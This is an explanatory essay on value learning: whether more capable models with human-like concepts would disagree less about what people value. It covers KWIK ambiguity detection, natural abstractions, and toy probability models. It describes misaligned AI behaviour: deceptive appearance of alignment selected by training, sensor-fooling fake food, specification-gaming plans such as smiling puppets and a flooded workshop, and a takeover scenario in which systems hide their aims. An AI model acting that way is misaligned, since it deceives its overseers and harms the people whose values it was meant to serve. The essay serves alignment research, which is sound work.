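# Would more capable models with human-like concepts disagree less about what people value?

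## What does it mean for two readings of the same value data to disagree?

Value learning is research on building artificial intelligence systems that learn what people want from examples. People label outcomes or plans as good or bad, the system fits a rule to those labels, and the rule then scores plans that nobody has labeled. Different rules can fit the labels equally well but give opposite answers about a plan unlike any of the examples. Researchers disagree about whether this ambiguity will shrink or grow as models become more capable.

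An old parable shows how the ambiguity arises. An army wants a neural network, a program that learns its own rule from examples, to spot tanks hiding among trees. Researchers photograph a wood with tanks in it and the same wood without them, then train the network on half of the pictures. It sorts the other half perfectly but does no better than chance on pictures taken later. Someone then notices that the pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and the ones without on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

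The story is almost certainly untrue. *Detecting Tanks* (2015) quotes a version from 1992 that already calls it a "legend". *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many contradictory retellings, some with the tanks photographed in sunshine and others with them photographed under clouds. It concludes that the story probably began with a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s.

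*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) applies the parable to values. Suppose that people give high marks to real cases of human happiness and low marks to real cases of pointless suffering. The rules "people are happy" and "human-shaped things display happiness" fit these marks equally well, because none of the examples contains a smiling mechanical puppet. A system that acted on the second rule might build many such puppets. Soares thought it entirely plausible that someone would forget to include puppets among the bad examples, since the point seems too obvious to need one.

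A *value hypothesis* is a candidate rule for judging outcomes or plans as good or bad, learned from examples of human judgement. It is *data-consistent* if it fits all the training judgements about as well as its rivals do. Two data-consistent value hypotheses *disagree* when they produce different verdicts on the same plan or different rankings of the same plans. Rankings matter because two plans can both count as good under each hypothesis but rank in opposite orders, so a system that carries out only its top choice will act differently depending on which hypothesis it uses. A *novel plan* changes something that the training examples held constant or never contained. A picnic on a different Saturday is not novel in this sense, but the puppets are, because in every training example a smiling human shape was a living person.

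In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues list detecting such cases, which they call *inductive ambiguity identification*, as one of eight research problems. They want a learner that would notice if its training set had no examples of one kind of tank in a certain kind of weather, and would ask its user how to handle that case. It should ask only when it needs to. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, raises the possibility of blocking the concept a system has learned and retraining the system to see whether a substantially different concept also fits.

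### Asking when the hypotheses split

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) gives the best-known formal treatment of such disagreement, a method usually abbreviated to KWIK. Its simplest version starts with a finite list of hypotheses. When a new case arrives, the learner computes each remaining hypothesis's answer. If all the answers match, the learner returns that answer. If any two differ, it returns ⊥ ("I don't know"), and a human supplies the correct answer. The learner then removes every hypothesis that got the case wrong. Each question removes at least one hypothesis, so a list of |H| hypotheses can lead to at most |H| − 1 questions, provided the human makes no errors.

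Li and colleagues illustrate the saving with a bar. One patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is also there. The owner doesn't know who either man is and wants to predict which groups will fight. With ten patrons there are 1,024 possible groups, and an owner who memorised outcomes might have to see all of them. But there are only 90 ways to assign the two roles, so an owner who lists the assignments and crosses off those that the outcomes rule out will need to see fewer than 90 outcomes.

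The method does not assume that new cases resemble old ones. Much of learning theory does, but a novel plan breaks that assumption. In KWIK learning, the limit on the number of questions holds even if an adversary chooses the cases. The rule for answering can also allow small differences between predictions. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* describes a learner that consults 100 experts and answers only when those with a good record so far give nearly the same probability.

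A learner can answer correctly without knowing which hypothesis is true. In another example from Li and colleagues, the cost of each road a traveller takes is a weighted sum of three features, with unknown weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃. The trips so far show that *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃ = 3 and that *w*₁ = 1. Both (1, 1, 1) and the true weights, (1, 2, 0), fit these facts. A road with the second and third features costs *w*₂ + *w*₃ = 2 under every set of weights that fits, so the learner can state its cost. A road with only the third feature costs *w*₃, which the trips don't determine, so the learner must return ⊥. A traveller who guessed (1, 1, 1) would keep to the usual route and never discover that a different one had a lower cost.

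For value learning, this means that data-consistent hypotheses may differ in content and do no harm, as long as they agree on the plans that come up. Consider a learner with three value hypotheses:

- The *welfare rule*: an outcome is good if the people in it feel happy.
- The *appearance rule*: an outcome is good if the human-shaped things in it look happy.
- The *lowland rule*: an outcome is good if the people in it feel happy and live below 2,000 metres.

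All the training examples come from lowland towns and show real people whose faces match their feelings, so the three rules fit the examples equally well. Two new plans then arrive.

| Value hypothesis | Open a pain clinic in a lowland town | Fill a warehouse with smiling puppets |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare rule | good | not good |
| Appearance rule | good | good |
| Lowland rule | good | not good |
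| Learner's response | answers "good" | returns ⊥ and asks a human |

The human replies that the warehouse is not good, so the learner rejects the appearance rule. The welfare rule and the lowland rule both still fit the data. They would disagree about a plan to settle people at 3,000 metres, but nobody has proposed one, so the learner has no reason to ask. This procedure is an *ambiguity detector*, which asks a human whenever hypotheses that fit the data disagree. Its guarantee depends on the list including a correct hypothesis from the start.

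### Disagreement among which hypotheses?

A real system does not come with a list of three rules, so researchers have to choose which hypotheses to count, and the amount of disagreement depends heavily on that choice. They could count every hypothesis that fits the data, only those with appreciable prior probability, or only those that actual training runs produce.

The most inclusive choice is to count every rule that fits the labels as a reading, which makes learning impossible. If there are |X| possible plans and a rule can mark each one good or bad in any pattern, there are 2^|X| rules. After people have labelled *n* plans, 2^(|X| − *n*) rules still fit. For any unlabelled plan, each of these rules can be paired with another that also fits the labels and differs only on that plan. Exactly half of the fitting rules therefore mark the plan good and half mark it bad, a standard result that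 Vidal's *Unbiased Learner* states for students of machine learning. Labelling other plans does not change this split, so an ambiguity detector using this set would have to ask people about every unlabelled plan. The set includes every rule that fits the labels, whatever concepts a model has, so by this measure more capable models would not disagree any less.

People avoid this problem because they don't take most of the rules that fit the data seriously. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* gives an example in which someone says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" fits, as do "odd numbers from 3 to 19", "primes from 3 to 19" and the bare list "3, 5, 13 and 19". "Odd numbers, except 11 and 4,007" fits too, but hardly anyone would think of it. Even the first four, more natural rules classify new numbers differently. Only "all odd numbers"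 includes 21, while both odd-number rules include 9 and the other two exclude it.

A learner can make this selection formally by giving each hypothesis a *prior probability*, a weight that reflects how plausible it is before any data arrive. The learner then multiplies that weight by how well the hypothesis predicts the data, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) applies this idea to a system that imitates a human demonstrator. The system keeps a "top set" of models whose updated weight exceeds a threshold, α, and queries the demonstrator often enough to keep disagreement within that set low. The true model stays in the top set with high probability, provided that α is much smaller than that model's prior. If α is too high, the learner may drop the true model and be left with models that agree on a falsehood, while a very low α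 readmits the odd rules and the questions that come with them. In one run with α at 10⁻¹⁴, many models were still in the top set after 1,000 steps.

It is unclear whether greater capability would reduce or increase disagreement among the plausible hypotheses. A model that shares human concepts may assign a high prior probability to the welfare rule and a very low one to the appearance rule, which would reduce disagreement. But a model with more concepts may also find many more rules that deserve some prior probability, which could increase disagreement.

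Training a modern network produces a single network, not such a list of weighted hypotheses, so the ambiguity becomes visible only when somebody trains another. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) did this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, for systems that process photographs, medical images, text and health records. They kept the data and model design the same but varied arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. The resulting models scored equally well on held-out examples similar to the training data, but their results differed on stress tests, which measure how a model behaves under a specific change. D'Amour and colleagues attribute this to *underspecification*, which means that the training data leave several equally good models that behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

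They separate this from failures in which the training data themselves favour the wrong rule. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. Using the ink would improve a model's score on those pictures, so a second training run would probably repeat the mistake. This is a *shared error*, a mistaken verdict that comparing the hypotheses can't reveal because they agree on it.

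Whether better models disagree less can therefore depend on which set we compare, the trained models or the plausible hypotheses. Suppose twenty large networks all learn to detect brightness from the tank photographs. Given a new picture of an empty wood in sunshine, they all classify it as containing a tank. The plausible hypotheses still disagree as much as before, because "there is a tank" fits the training pictures just as well as brightness does and gives the opposite answer for the new one. Trained models may also disagree because of chance details of training, even where a careful observer would find only one reading plausible. Agreement among trained models is easy to measure, but it is good evidence about the plausible hypotheses only if training produces a representative sample of them.

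### Which disagreements matter

A count of disagreements also gives trivial and disastrous ones equal weight. Soares imagined a system that receives examples of happy people and tries to resolve their ambiguities one at a time. It asks its programmers about wind patterns for the first week and differences in elevation for the second. By the time it asks whether people need brains, the programmers have long since lost interest. All of these questions are legitimate, since the examples do not show which of these features matter to the value of an outcome. People find it obvious that brains matter more, but a system would need some way to work that out.

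A disagreement matters if settling it could change which plan the system carries out, and it matters more if the wrong plan would do serious harm. The disagreement between the welfare rule and the lowland rule is harmless in a system that only plans for lowland towns. The appearance rule becomes dangerous as soon as making puppets takes fewer resources than making people happy. A model could therefore eliminate nearly all of its disagreements and still keep the one that leads to the warehouse, or it could have thousands that never affect a decision.

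Searching for the best plan makes a dangerous disagreement more likely to affect a decision. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* describes how the best-scoring plan tends to be an extreme one that looks strange to the people who set the goal. Suppose that a rule counts smiling human-shaped things and ignores their size. A system with a fixed amount of material can make the most figures by making each one as small as possible, so the best plan under this rule is a vast number of microscopic smiling figures. Size is an unconstrained variable in this example, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Soares quotes, observed that a system optimising only some of the relevant variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

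The variables that a rule leaves free are often ones that the training examples held constant. In ordinary life, things that smile like humans are roughly human-sized, so everyday examples give a learner little reason to take size into account. Optimisation then pushes the system towards novel plans, where hypotheses that fit the data are most likely to disagree. A weaker system with the same rule might do nothing worrying, because it can produce smiles only by making people happy. According to Arbital, the extreme solution may appear only after the system gains new options. A test on a random sample of everyday plans could therefore find close agreement among hypotheses that would disagree badly about the plan the system ends up choosing.

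### The two views

On the optimistic view, a rich model that shares human concepts will give little weight to readings like the appearance rule, and the remaining readings will agree even on novel plans. Soares allowed that a system with a refined enough model of humans may already have the data to deduce that people care more about brains than about breezes. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that human values have a rational structure that lets a learner infer some of them from others. A related hope is that many different learners will find the same useful summaries of the world, called *natural abstractions*.

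On the opposing view, ambiguity grows with capability. A stronger model draws more distinctions, so more rules fit the same examples. It can also find plans further from those examples, where the rules lead to different choices. Taylor and colleagues warned that smarter systems are also better at finding loopholes in the procedures used to train and test them.

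## Why might human-like concepts make the readings agree?

The optimistic view rests on an argument about concepts, which runs in six steps:

1. A system that has to predict the world with limited capacity does best with compact summaries, such as "tree", that leave out most of the detail.
2. Different learners in the same world find roughly the same summaries.
3. Ordinary human concepts are among them.
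4. People's values are about things that those concepts pick out.
5. A model with these concepts therefore needs only a few labelled examples to find the rule that people had in mind, because few other rules built from its concepts will fit.
6. Any rules that still fit will agree with the intended one, even on novel plans.

The first three steps make up the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which the independent AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed over several years. Even if all three are true, the conclusion could still be false, because two systems can have the same concepts and attach different values to them. The conclusion also depends on the step from shared concepts to shared verdicts, which none of the theorems about natural abstractions covers.

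### Why different learners might find the same summaries

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth uses a tree to explain natural abstractions. Calling a mass of atoms "a tree" discards the positions of its molecules and the exact pattern of its bark. An observer across a field loses nothing, because the random motion of the air in between wipes out any trace of where one molecule was. A natural abstraction keeps all the information about a thing that matters far away, and it stays much the same for any distant place we choose.

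*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) sets out and criticises Wentworth's theory, and gives the example of a mouse running from a cat. The movement of each hair on the cat never affects the mouse in a way the mouse could predict, but the cat's position and direction do. An animal with quite different goals would also need to track both.

One of Wentworth's early results, the *telephone theorem*, makes this more exact. It concerns a chain of variables X₁, X₂, X₃, ... in which each depends only on the one before. The mutual information I(X₁; Xₙ) measures how much knowing Xₙ reduces uncertainty about X₁. It can't rise along the chain or fall below zero, so it must level off. Far enough along, each link therefore passes on any information about X₁ that remains with almost no loss. Wentworth identifies natural abstractions with this surviving information.

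A simulation of every molecule in a forest would predict everything the trees do without using the concept "tree". Brains and neural networks can't move that much information around, so they have to compress it into summaries such as "tree". Wentworth points out that networks trained only to predict often contain a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, that responds to trees. But the need to compress weakens as systems grow, and Chan and colleagues accept that larger systems may track things in more detail than people can handle.

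Two systems can both predict well without using the same summaries. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, Wentworth describes a system that encrypts everything on the way in and decrypts it on the way out. It could perform perfectly with what looks like noise in the middle. He expects training and evolution to avoid such designs because both favour solutions that keep working when the data or the system's internal settings change slightly. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, mentions a possibly related finding that neural networks can memorise random labels for images of random pixels but take longer to do so than to learn real images.

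### What the theorems establish

The most developed mathematics on this question is about *latent variables*, which a model uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly. For example, the temperature of a gas is a latent variable for a model that observes only the molecules. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one learner can be sure that it can express its latent variable in terms of another learner's.

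Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world that both learners observe, and let Λ be a latent variable in one learner's model. Wentworth and Lorell call Λ a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ].
- *Redundancy*: either part alone is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. In the approximate version, the uncertainty that remains after seeing one part, H(Λ | Xᵢ), is at most a small number ε.

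Temperature meets both conditions, at least approximately, for two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium. It is redundant because measuring either chunk gives nearly the same temperature. It also mediates between the chunks, because once we know the temperature, we learn almost nothing about the exact motions of the molecules in one chunk from those in the other.

The central theorem is that any variable that satisfies mediation determines every variable that satisfies redundancy. Suppose Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and a second variable, Λ′, can be worked out from either one alone. Then X₁ and X₂ share the information in Λ′. Λ contains all the information they share, so Λ′ can also be worked out from Λ. If the two conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once Λ is known, H(Λ′ | Λ), is at most ε_med + 2ε_red, the mediation error plus twice the redundancy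 error.

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias. Carol flips it 1,000 times and records the median result, then repeats this. The two medians nearly always match, so either batch gives a good estimate of the other's median, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The flips are independent once we know the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

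Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but use different latent variables as their concepts. If Alice's variable is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, then Alice's is a function of Bob's, however strange his model is. If both are natural, each is a function of the other. Only a natural variable guarantees Alice that hers will be a function of Bob's. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂, so Alice's must be computable from X₁ alone. He could also use X₂, so hers must be computable from X₂ alone as well, which means it must satisfy redundancy.

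In the optimistic argument, Alice could be a person and Bob a neural network. The theorem would then guarantee that the network's model contains enough information to recover the person's concept, even though nobody designed the network to think like a person. But the guarantee has several limits.

A natural latent doesn't always exist. An exact one exists only when we can compute some quantity from either of two parts of the world and the parts are independent once we know that quantity.

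Alice and Bob must also make the same predictions about the parts of the world in question. Wentworth and Lorell found in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) that nearly matching predictions can still lead to very different natural latents, because mixing in a tiny share of another distribution can change the latents a great deal. A more capable model should predict many things better than people do, so the theorem applies only to those observations on which its predictions and ours still match.

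A concept may also fail to carry over to a new setting. Redness may be a natural latent across the parts of a marker pen and across the parts of a car, but that alone doesn't make it the same redness in both. This problem led Wentworth and Lorell to the theorem in *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024). They show that if a latent variable is natural over a mixture of situations, and remains so when the proportions change, then it is approximately natural within each situation. The theorem doesn't cover situations outside the mixture, and a novel plan may lead to one.

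Finally, the theorems are about prediction and contain no goals or preferences. They could show that two people have exactly the same concept of temperature, but not that both want the room at 20 degrees.

### Objections to the theory

Chan and colleagues divide Wentworth's programme into nine claims and argue that the theorems support few of them. As of 2023, no theorem showed that different learners converge on the same abstractions. Wentworth largely accepted this criticism and said he had once been too excited about how much he had proved. In their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuition, but no proof, for why learners would converge. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains how two parts of the world are related, so a learner with limited bandwidth will often end up using it.

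The mathematics also doesn't show that natural abstractions come in separate units. Any small patch of a rotating gear reveals the gear's speed of rotation, ω, and its temperature, T, so it also reveals every blend *a*ω + *b*T, for any numbers *a* and *b*. People have words for speed and temperature but not for the blends, and redundancy alone doesn't explain why. Chan and colleagues mention a related worry from Charlie Steiner, that there may be too many very similar natural abstractions for the idea to be useful in alignment.

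The results can also depend on how we divide up the world. For example, two particles on a line might always be both to the left of a central point or both to the right. We can tell from either particle's position which side the other is on, so this information is redundant. We could instead describe the same system by the particles' centre of mass and the distance between them, and we couldn't infer anything about one of these numbers from the other. Physicists use both descriptions. Wentworth replied that the universe has a strongly preferred division, because things directly affect only what is near them, and a learner's senses won't normally combine distant patches of space. The critics remained sceptical, since describing a large group of particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it also seems reasonable.

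Two systems may contain the same information, yet one may be unable to read the other's version of it. A well-encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but a reader without the key can't recover it in any practical amount of time. If a model's concept of happiness were related to ours in this way, the theorem would still hold, but nobody could use the translation. Wentworth agreed with this objection and called it the main thing he was working on.

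Chan and colleagues also objected that the theorems available in 2023 described what happens at infinite distance. A gear's rotation matters to someone standing beside it but not to anyone in another galaxy, so an infinite limit would discard a useful concept. The 2025 theorems largely answer this objection, since they apply to two ordinary parts of the world and include explicit error bounds. By 2023, Wentworth had run some simple checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits, but no one had run major experiments. One of the critics later wrote that the objections still stood.

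### Are people's concepts and values among the shared summaries?

Part of Wentworth's evidence that human concepts are natural is that babies learn what "apple" means after one or two examples. He estimates that there are about 2 to the power of 2^1,000,000 ways to sort one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples. A learner that considered all of them would need around 2^1,000,000 labelled images, so babies must already have a short list of things a word could plausibly mean. This is good evidence that people share such a list, but they may share it because their brains are similar. As Chan and colleagues point out, similarities between human minds are only weak evidence about minds in general.

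Shared concepts can have vague edges too. Filan asked Wentworth about whales, which people once counted as fish. Wentworth answered that a concept is like a cluster of similar things, and that we can describe the typical fish precisely without drawing a sharp line around the cluster. A whale is near the edge of both the fish and mammal clusters, and which grouping is more useful depends on whether we are studying body shape or genes. Vague edges are harmless for most purposes, but a novel plan may well produce cases near the edge of "person", "consent" or "harm". Two learners with the same cluster could then draw the line in different places and judge those cases differently.

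It is easier to show that people's values are about high-level things. Wentworth says he cares about his trousers, windows and trees, and very little about fluctuations in quantum fields. He therefore treats values as functions of the variables in a person's model of the world. A learner restricted to such functions can ignore nearly all the rules that can be written in terms of fundamental physics. In the earlier count, half of all the rules that fit the labels classify any given new plan as good. This restriction would remove most of the rules responsible for that even split.

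*Alignment By Default* makes the stronger claim that a predictive model will probably contain human values in a form that is easy to find. A molecule-by-molecule simulation of some people would in a sense contain everything about their values, just as a simulation of a forest contains everything about its trees. But to use those values as a goal, someone would need to know how to locate them in the simulation. Wentworth calls the way to locate them the *embedding* of values in the model. Predictive networks have simple embeddings of trees, and he expects the same for values. He compares people's values to trees' branching patterns, with "human" as the natural abstraction and values as part of the information it summarises. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would have a simple embedding of human values.

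He later raised his estimate to at least 85% that the things people care about are natural abstractions. He said his earlier 70% was the probability that both this and the natural abstraction hypothesis were true. He was less certain that "human values" are themselves a natural abstraction, mainly because values can vary widely between cultures.

Under the redundancy condition, "human values" can be a natural latent over the behaviour of two societies, X₁ and X₂, only if an observer could work out those values from either society's behaviour alone. That is impossible where the societies value different things. The values they share might still satisfy the condition, but may not be enough to judge a plan the societies disagree about.

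### From shared concepts to shared verdicts

Suppose a model has every human concept. The optimistic argument still depends on a few examples being enough to single out the right rule. If the model's concepts supplied a million candidate rules and each example eliminated half of those remaining, twenty examples would leave about one. Filan compared this with a standard idea in learning theory, that a learner choosing from a small set of rules will probably get new cases right if it gets the training cases right. That reasoning normally assumes that the new cases resemble the training cases. It also assumes that the rules give different answers on some of the examples, since an example can't eliminate a rule that gets it right.

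Giving a model human concepts removes the bizarre rules that no person could state, but it doesn't remove any of the three rival rules from the pain clinic example. Any adult understands the concepts those rules use. The welfare rule uses "person" and "happy", the appearance rule uses "human-shaped" and "looks happy", and the lowland rule adds a limit on altitude.

A little algebra shows what sharing concepts does achieve. Let *w* be the share of people in an outcome who feel happy, and let *a* be the share of human-shaped things that look happy. Suppose that *w* = *a* in every training example and that people's ratings equal this number. Then each of the rules

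score = α*w* + (1 − α)*a*, with α anywhere from 0 to 1,

fits the ratings perfectly. In a warehouse full of smiling puppets and no people, we can set *w* to 0, and *a* is 1. The score is therefore 1 − α, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If natural abstractions do come in separate units, a model may ignore the blends and consider only *w* and *a* themselves. That would reduce infinitely many readings to two, but those two disagree about the warehouse as much as any pair could.

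To favour *w* over *a*, the model needs some basis for inferring that people had happiness in mind. A ready-made concept of what people value would help. A model with a good concept of this kind would predict that people don't want puppets, even if nobody had thought to label any. Wentworth gives the example of asking an AI system how to make an unusual material. The person asking also doesn't want the system to cover the Earth in solar panels to power the process, but probably wouldn't think to say so. No list could include every such condition, but a model that treated the examples as evidence about what people value could supply the missing ones. The conclusion therefore requires the model to have a concept of human values and use it to interpret the labels, which is more than sharing a vocabulary with people.

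Wentworth's 2020 estimates separate having a concept of human values from using it. In the proposed route, developers first train a model for prediction. They then train a second system on data about what people want and give it access to the first model. If the first model contains a simple embedding of human values, the second system can score well by using it.

| What would have to happen | Wentworth's estimate in 2020 | Condition |
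|---|---|---|
| Training for prediction produces a simple embedding of human values | about 70% | none stated |
| Further training produces a system aligned with those values | 10–20% | the simple embedding exists |
| The whole route works in the short term | about 10% | none stated |
| The whole route works in the long term | perhaps half of the short-term figure | none stated |

Multiplying the first two estimates gives 7–14%, consistent with his overall figure of about 10%. These are one researcher's judgements, not based on any experiment or formal model. Still, Wentworth is a leading advocate of the idea that models will share our concepts, and he thought a model was much more likely to contain human values than to act on them as a result of training.

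Wentworth had two main reasons for the low second figure. The first was that the system might learn to predict the data-collection process instead of the values that process was meant to measure. To avoid this, the data would have to be good enough to point towards human values but too noisy for the system to work out how people had collected them, and he was unsure any data could be both. The second was deception. Developers who try many training methods and keep the systems that seem to behave well may select for the appearance of alignment. Wentworth thought this could happen without any intention to deceive.

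His figures are about whether a system acquires the right values, not whether the readings that fit its data agree. The readings could all agree because each predicts what the raters would say, and they would then share the raters' mistakes. A system could also act on the right reading while several others still fit its data, in which case an ambiguity detector would keep triggering questions about plans the system was already judging correctly.

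## Why might ambiguity grow with capability instead?

A more capable system could face more disagreement for three reasons. It has more concepts, so it can form more rules that fit the same examples. It has more options, so its plans can change more of what the examples held constant. And if it searches for the plan with the best score, it may choose one that other rules that also fit the examples would score very differently.

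Suppose a model can represent 20 yes-or-no features that never varied in the examples, such as whether people live below 2,000 metres. Any rule that fits the examples then has variants that also require some of these features to keep their usual values. The lowland rule is one such variant of the welfare rule. Twenty features produce 2²⁰ variants, just over a million, and all of them fit the examples. Most deserve a very low prior probability, but a model without these concepts couldn't form them at all.

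Less disagreement does not make the simpler model safer. If altitude matters, a model with no concept of altitude will misjudge the town at 3,000 metres, and none of its hypotheses will disagree. Taylor and colleagues make a similar point about the tank pictures. A classifier could become uncertain about exactly those pictures whose classification depends on light, but only if it has a variable for how much light levels matter. Some of the extra disagreement in a richer model would therefore be an improvement, because it would turn shared errors into questions that a human can answer.

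More options can cause disagreement even when the concepts stay the same. Taylor and colleagues imagine people training a system to put food in a room. A camera and a scale record each object, and people label the readings from food as good. These labels fit both "there is food in the room" and "the readings look like those from food." The two interpretations give the same results while the system can only fetch things from a kitchen, but different results once it can make a fake sandwich with the weight and appearance of a real one. Developers could add sensors that are harder to fool, but Taylor and colleagues doubt that this would work for highly capable systems.

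Separately, search affects which of the available plans a system carries out. Arbital uses the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who wants a cauldron filled and expects to need about four buckets of water. If the system's score rises with the amount of water touching the inside of the cauldron, the best plan floods the workshop. If a rule forbids the system from moving more than 50 kilograms, it builds other machines to move the water. Even if the score is 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for anything else, the system has a reason to keep pouring, since this might raise the chance of a full cauldron from 99.9% to 99.99%. A system that picked at random among ordinary ways to fill a cauldron would seldom cause a flood.

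### A toy model of both views

Simple arithmetic can show how better concepts and greater capability have opposite effects on ambiguity. Suppose a plan alters *r* features that were constant in training. Each value hypothesis has probability *p* of treating any given feature as mattering, independently of the other features and hypotheses.

Two hypotheses differ on a feature if one treats it as mattering and the other doesn't, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). They agree on all *r* features with probability (1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*))^*r*. The probability that they differ on at least one is therefore

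1 − (1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*))^*r*.

| | *r* = 1 | *r* = 5 | *r* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.97 | almost 1 |
| *p* = 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.095 | 0.63 |

Better concepts push *p* towards 0 for features like wind patterns and towards 1 for features like whether people have brains, and both changes bring the hypotheses into agreement. But greater capability raises *r*. When *p* is small, the chance that two hypotheses differ depends mainly on the product of *p* and *r*, so if a system's plans alter ten times as many features, *p* must be about ten times smaller to keep that chance the same. At *p* = 0.01, a plan has to alter about 35 features before two hypotheses are as likely to differ as they were on a single feature at *p* = 0.5.

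These figures are for two hypotheses, but an ambiguity detector asks a question if any two on its list disagree. With ten hypotheses, *p* = 0.01 and *r* = 5, there is about a 40% chance that they don't all treat the five features alike, compared with 9.5% for two. So the extra rules a richer model can form also matter here, if they are plausible enough to make the list.

Two rules can differ on a feature and still reach the same verdict. For example, they may disagree about whether altitude matters but both approve of a mountain hospital because its benefits are so large. If each difference had only a one-in-ten chance of changing the verdict, again independently, the 0.63 in the table would fall to about 0.09.

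The independence assumption could also mislead in either direction. Someone who thinks wind doesn't matter to the value of an outcome probably thinks the same about humidity and cloud cover. If either all 50 features mattered or none did under each hypothesis, two hypotheses would differ with probability 0.02, however many features the plan changed. A good abstraction might help in this way, because one decision about "weather" would settle dozens of smaller ones.

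A low average *p* can also hide one contested feature. Suppose every hypothesis ignores 49 of the 50 features but has an even chance of treating the last one as mattering. The average *p* is still 0.01, but the chance of a difference is now 0.5 for any plan that alters the contested feature, even if it alters nothing else. A model could therefore settle whether nearly every feature matters and still disagree about half of these plans.

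### What a search adds

Suppose the hypotheses disagree about 1% of plans, and a system considers 500 plans drawn independently. The chance that at least one is disputed is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. If better concepts cut the disputed share to 0.01%, a search through 50,000 plans would still have a 99.3% chance of including a disputed plan.

This does not show that the system will choose a disputed plan. On average, only five of the 500 plans are disputed. If a plan's score is unrelated to whether it is disputed, the highest-scoring plan has a 1% chance of being disputed, the same as a plan picked at random.

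How often the system chooses a disputed plan depends on how the disputed plans score. Suppose exactly five plans are disputed and the other 495 have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the disputed scores are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the chance that at least one exceeds 1 is 1 − 0.5⁵, so the system chooses a disputed plan about 97% of the time. If the disputed scores lie between 0 and 0.5, the system almost never chooses one.

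There is some reason to expect disputed plans to score well. A system's rule can overrate a plan only where the rule differs from the one people intended, and such plans can take few resources to carry out, just as puppets take fewer resources to make than happy people. Arbital describes an exception in which the system's rule covers everything people care about, so a search would have no valuable feature left to sacrifice. People who hold the optimistic view hope for something close to this.

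The 500 plans may not be independent either. If they are minor variations on five ideas, and the variations on each idea are either all disputed or all undisputed, the chance of finding a disputed plan falls to about 5%.

A system with a list of hypotheses could also discard every plan on which the hypotheses disagree and choose from the rest. It would lose little if one of the remaining plans scored nearly as well as those it discarded. But if all the hypotheses overrate the same plan, the system won't discard it, and a search for high scores is likely to find it.

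### Would an advanced system use human concepts at all?

In the toy model, better concepts can bring *p* close to 0 or 1. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that advanced systems will have the concepts this requires. In 2022 he wrote that an AI system doesn't build its thoughts from the concepts people use and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale".

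Wentworth examines this view in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024). A "delta" is a small difference in assumptions that accounts for most of the difference between two people's conclusions. Wentworth's best guess is that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis and expects AI systems to have an alien *ontology*, meaning a set of basic concepts for representing the world that doesn't match ours. He then works out what would follow:

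1. People build systems that pursue goals and are so powerful that people have almost no bargaining power against them.
2. These systems can't faithfully represent human concepts, perhaps because a full translation would be too long to fit inside them.
3. Instructions and values therefore take on meanings that people didn't intend. A system that wanted to keep "humans" around would apply its own concept, and might replace people with something cheaper that we wouldn't call human.
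4. The mismatch grows as the systems become more powerful.
5. A system eventually pushes hard enough on the world for the translation to fail, with fatal results.

Wentworth adds that such systems would foresee the conflict and have a reason to hide their aims. He calls the second step an oversimplification. More realistically, he says, a translation exists but is long, so developers would need great precision to get it into the system. If natural abstraction fails, he would consider a 99% chance of doom reasonable. He puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right on this point at about 10–20%.

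Models' concepts might drift from human ones as capability grows, because many human concepts suit minds with human limits. People treat a tossed coin as a matter of chance because they can't work out how it will land. A system that could calculate the result from the coin's spin and the movement of the air would have less use for the idea of chance when predicting the toss.

Yudkowsky's comment under Wentworth's essay is milder than his 2022 statement. He expects an advanced system to have some recognisable concepts for predicting the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects larger differences in concepts about actions, and the largest in *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" is an example, because difficulty isn't a property of the environment, and a system with nothing like effort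 might not have the concept. He considers human values heavily reflective. If he is right, a model could share people's concepts of trees and temperature but not the concepts it needs to judge a novel plan.

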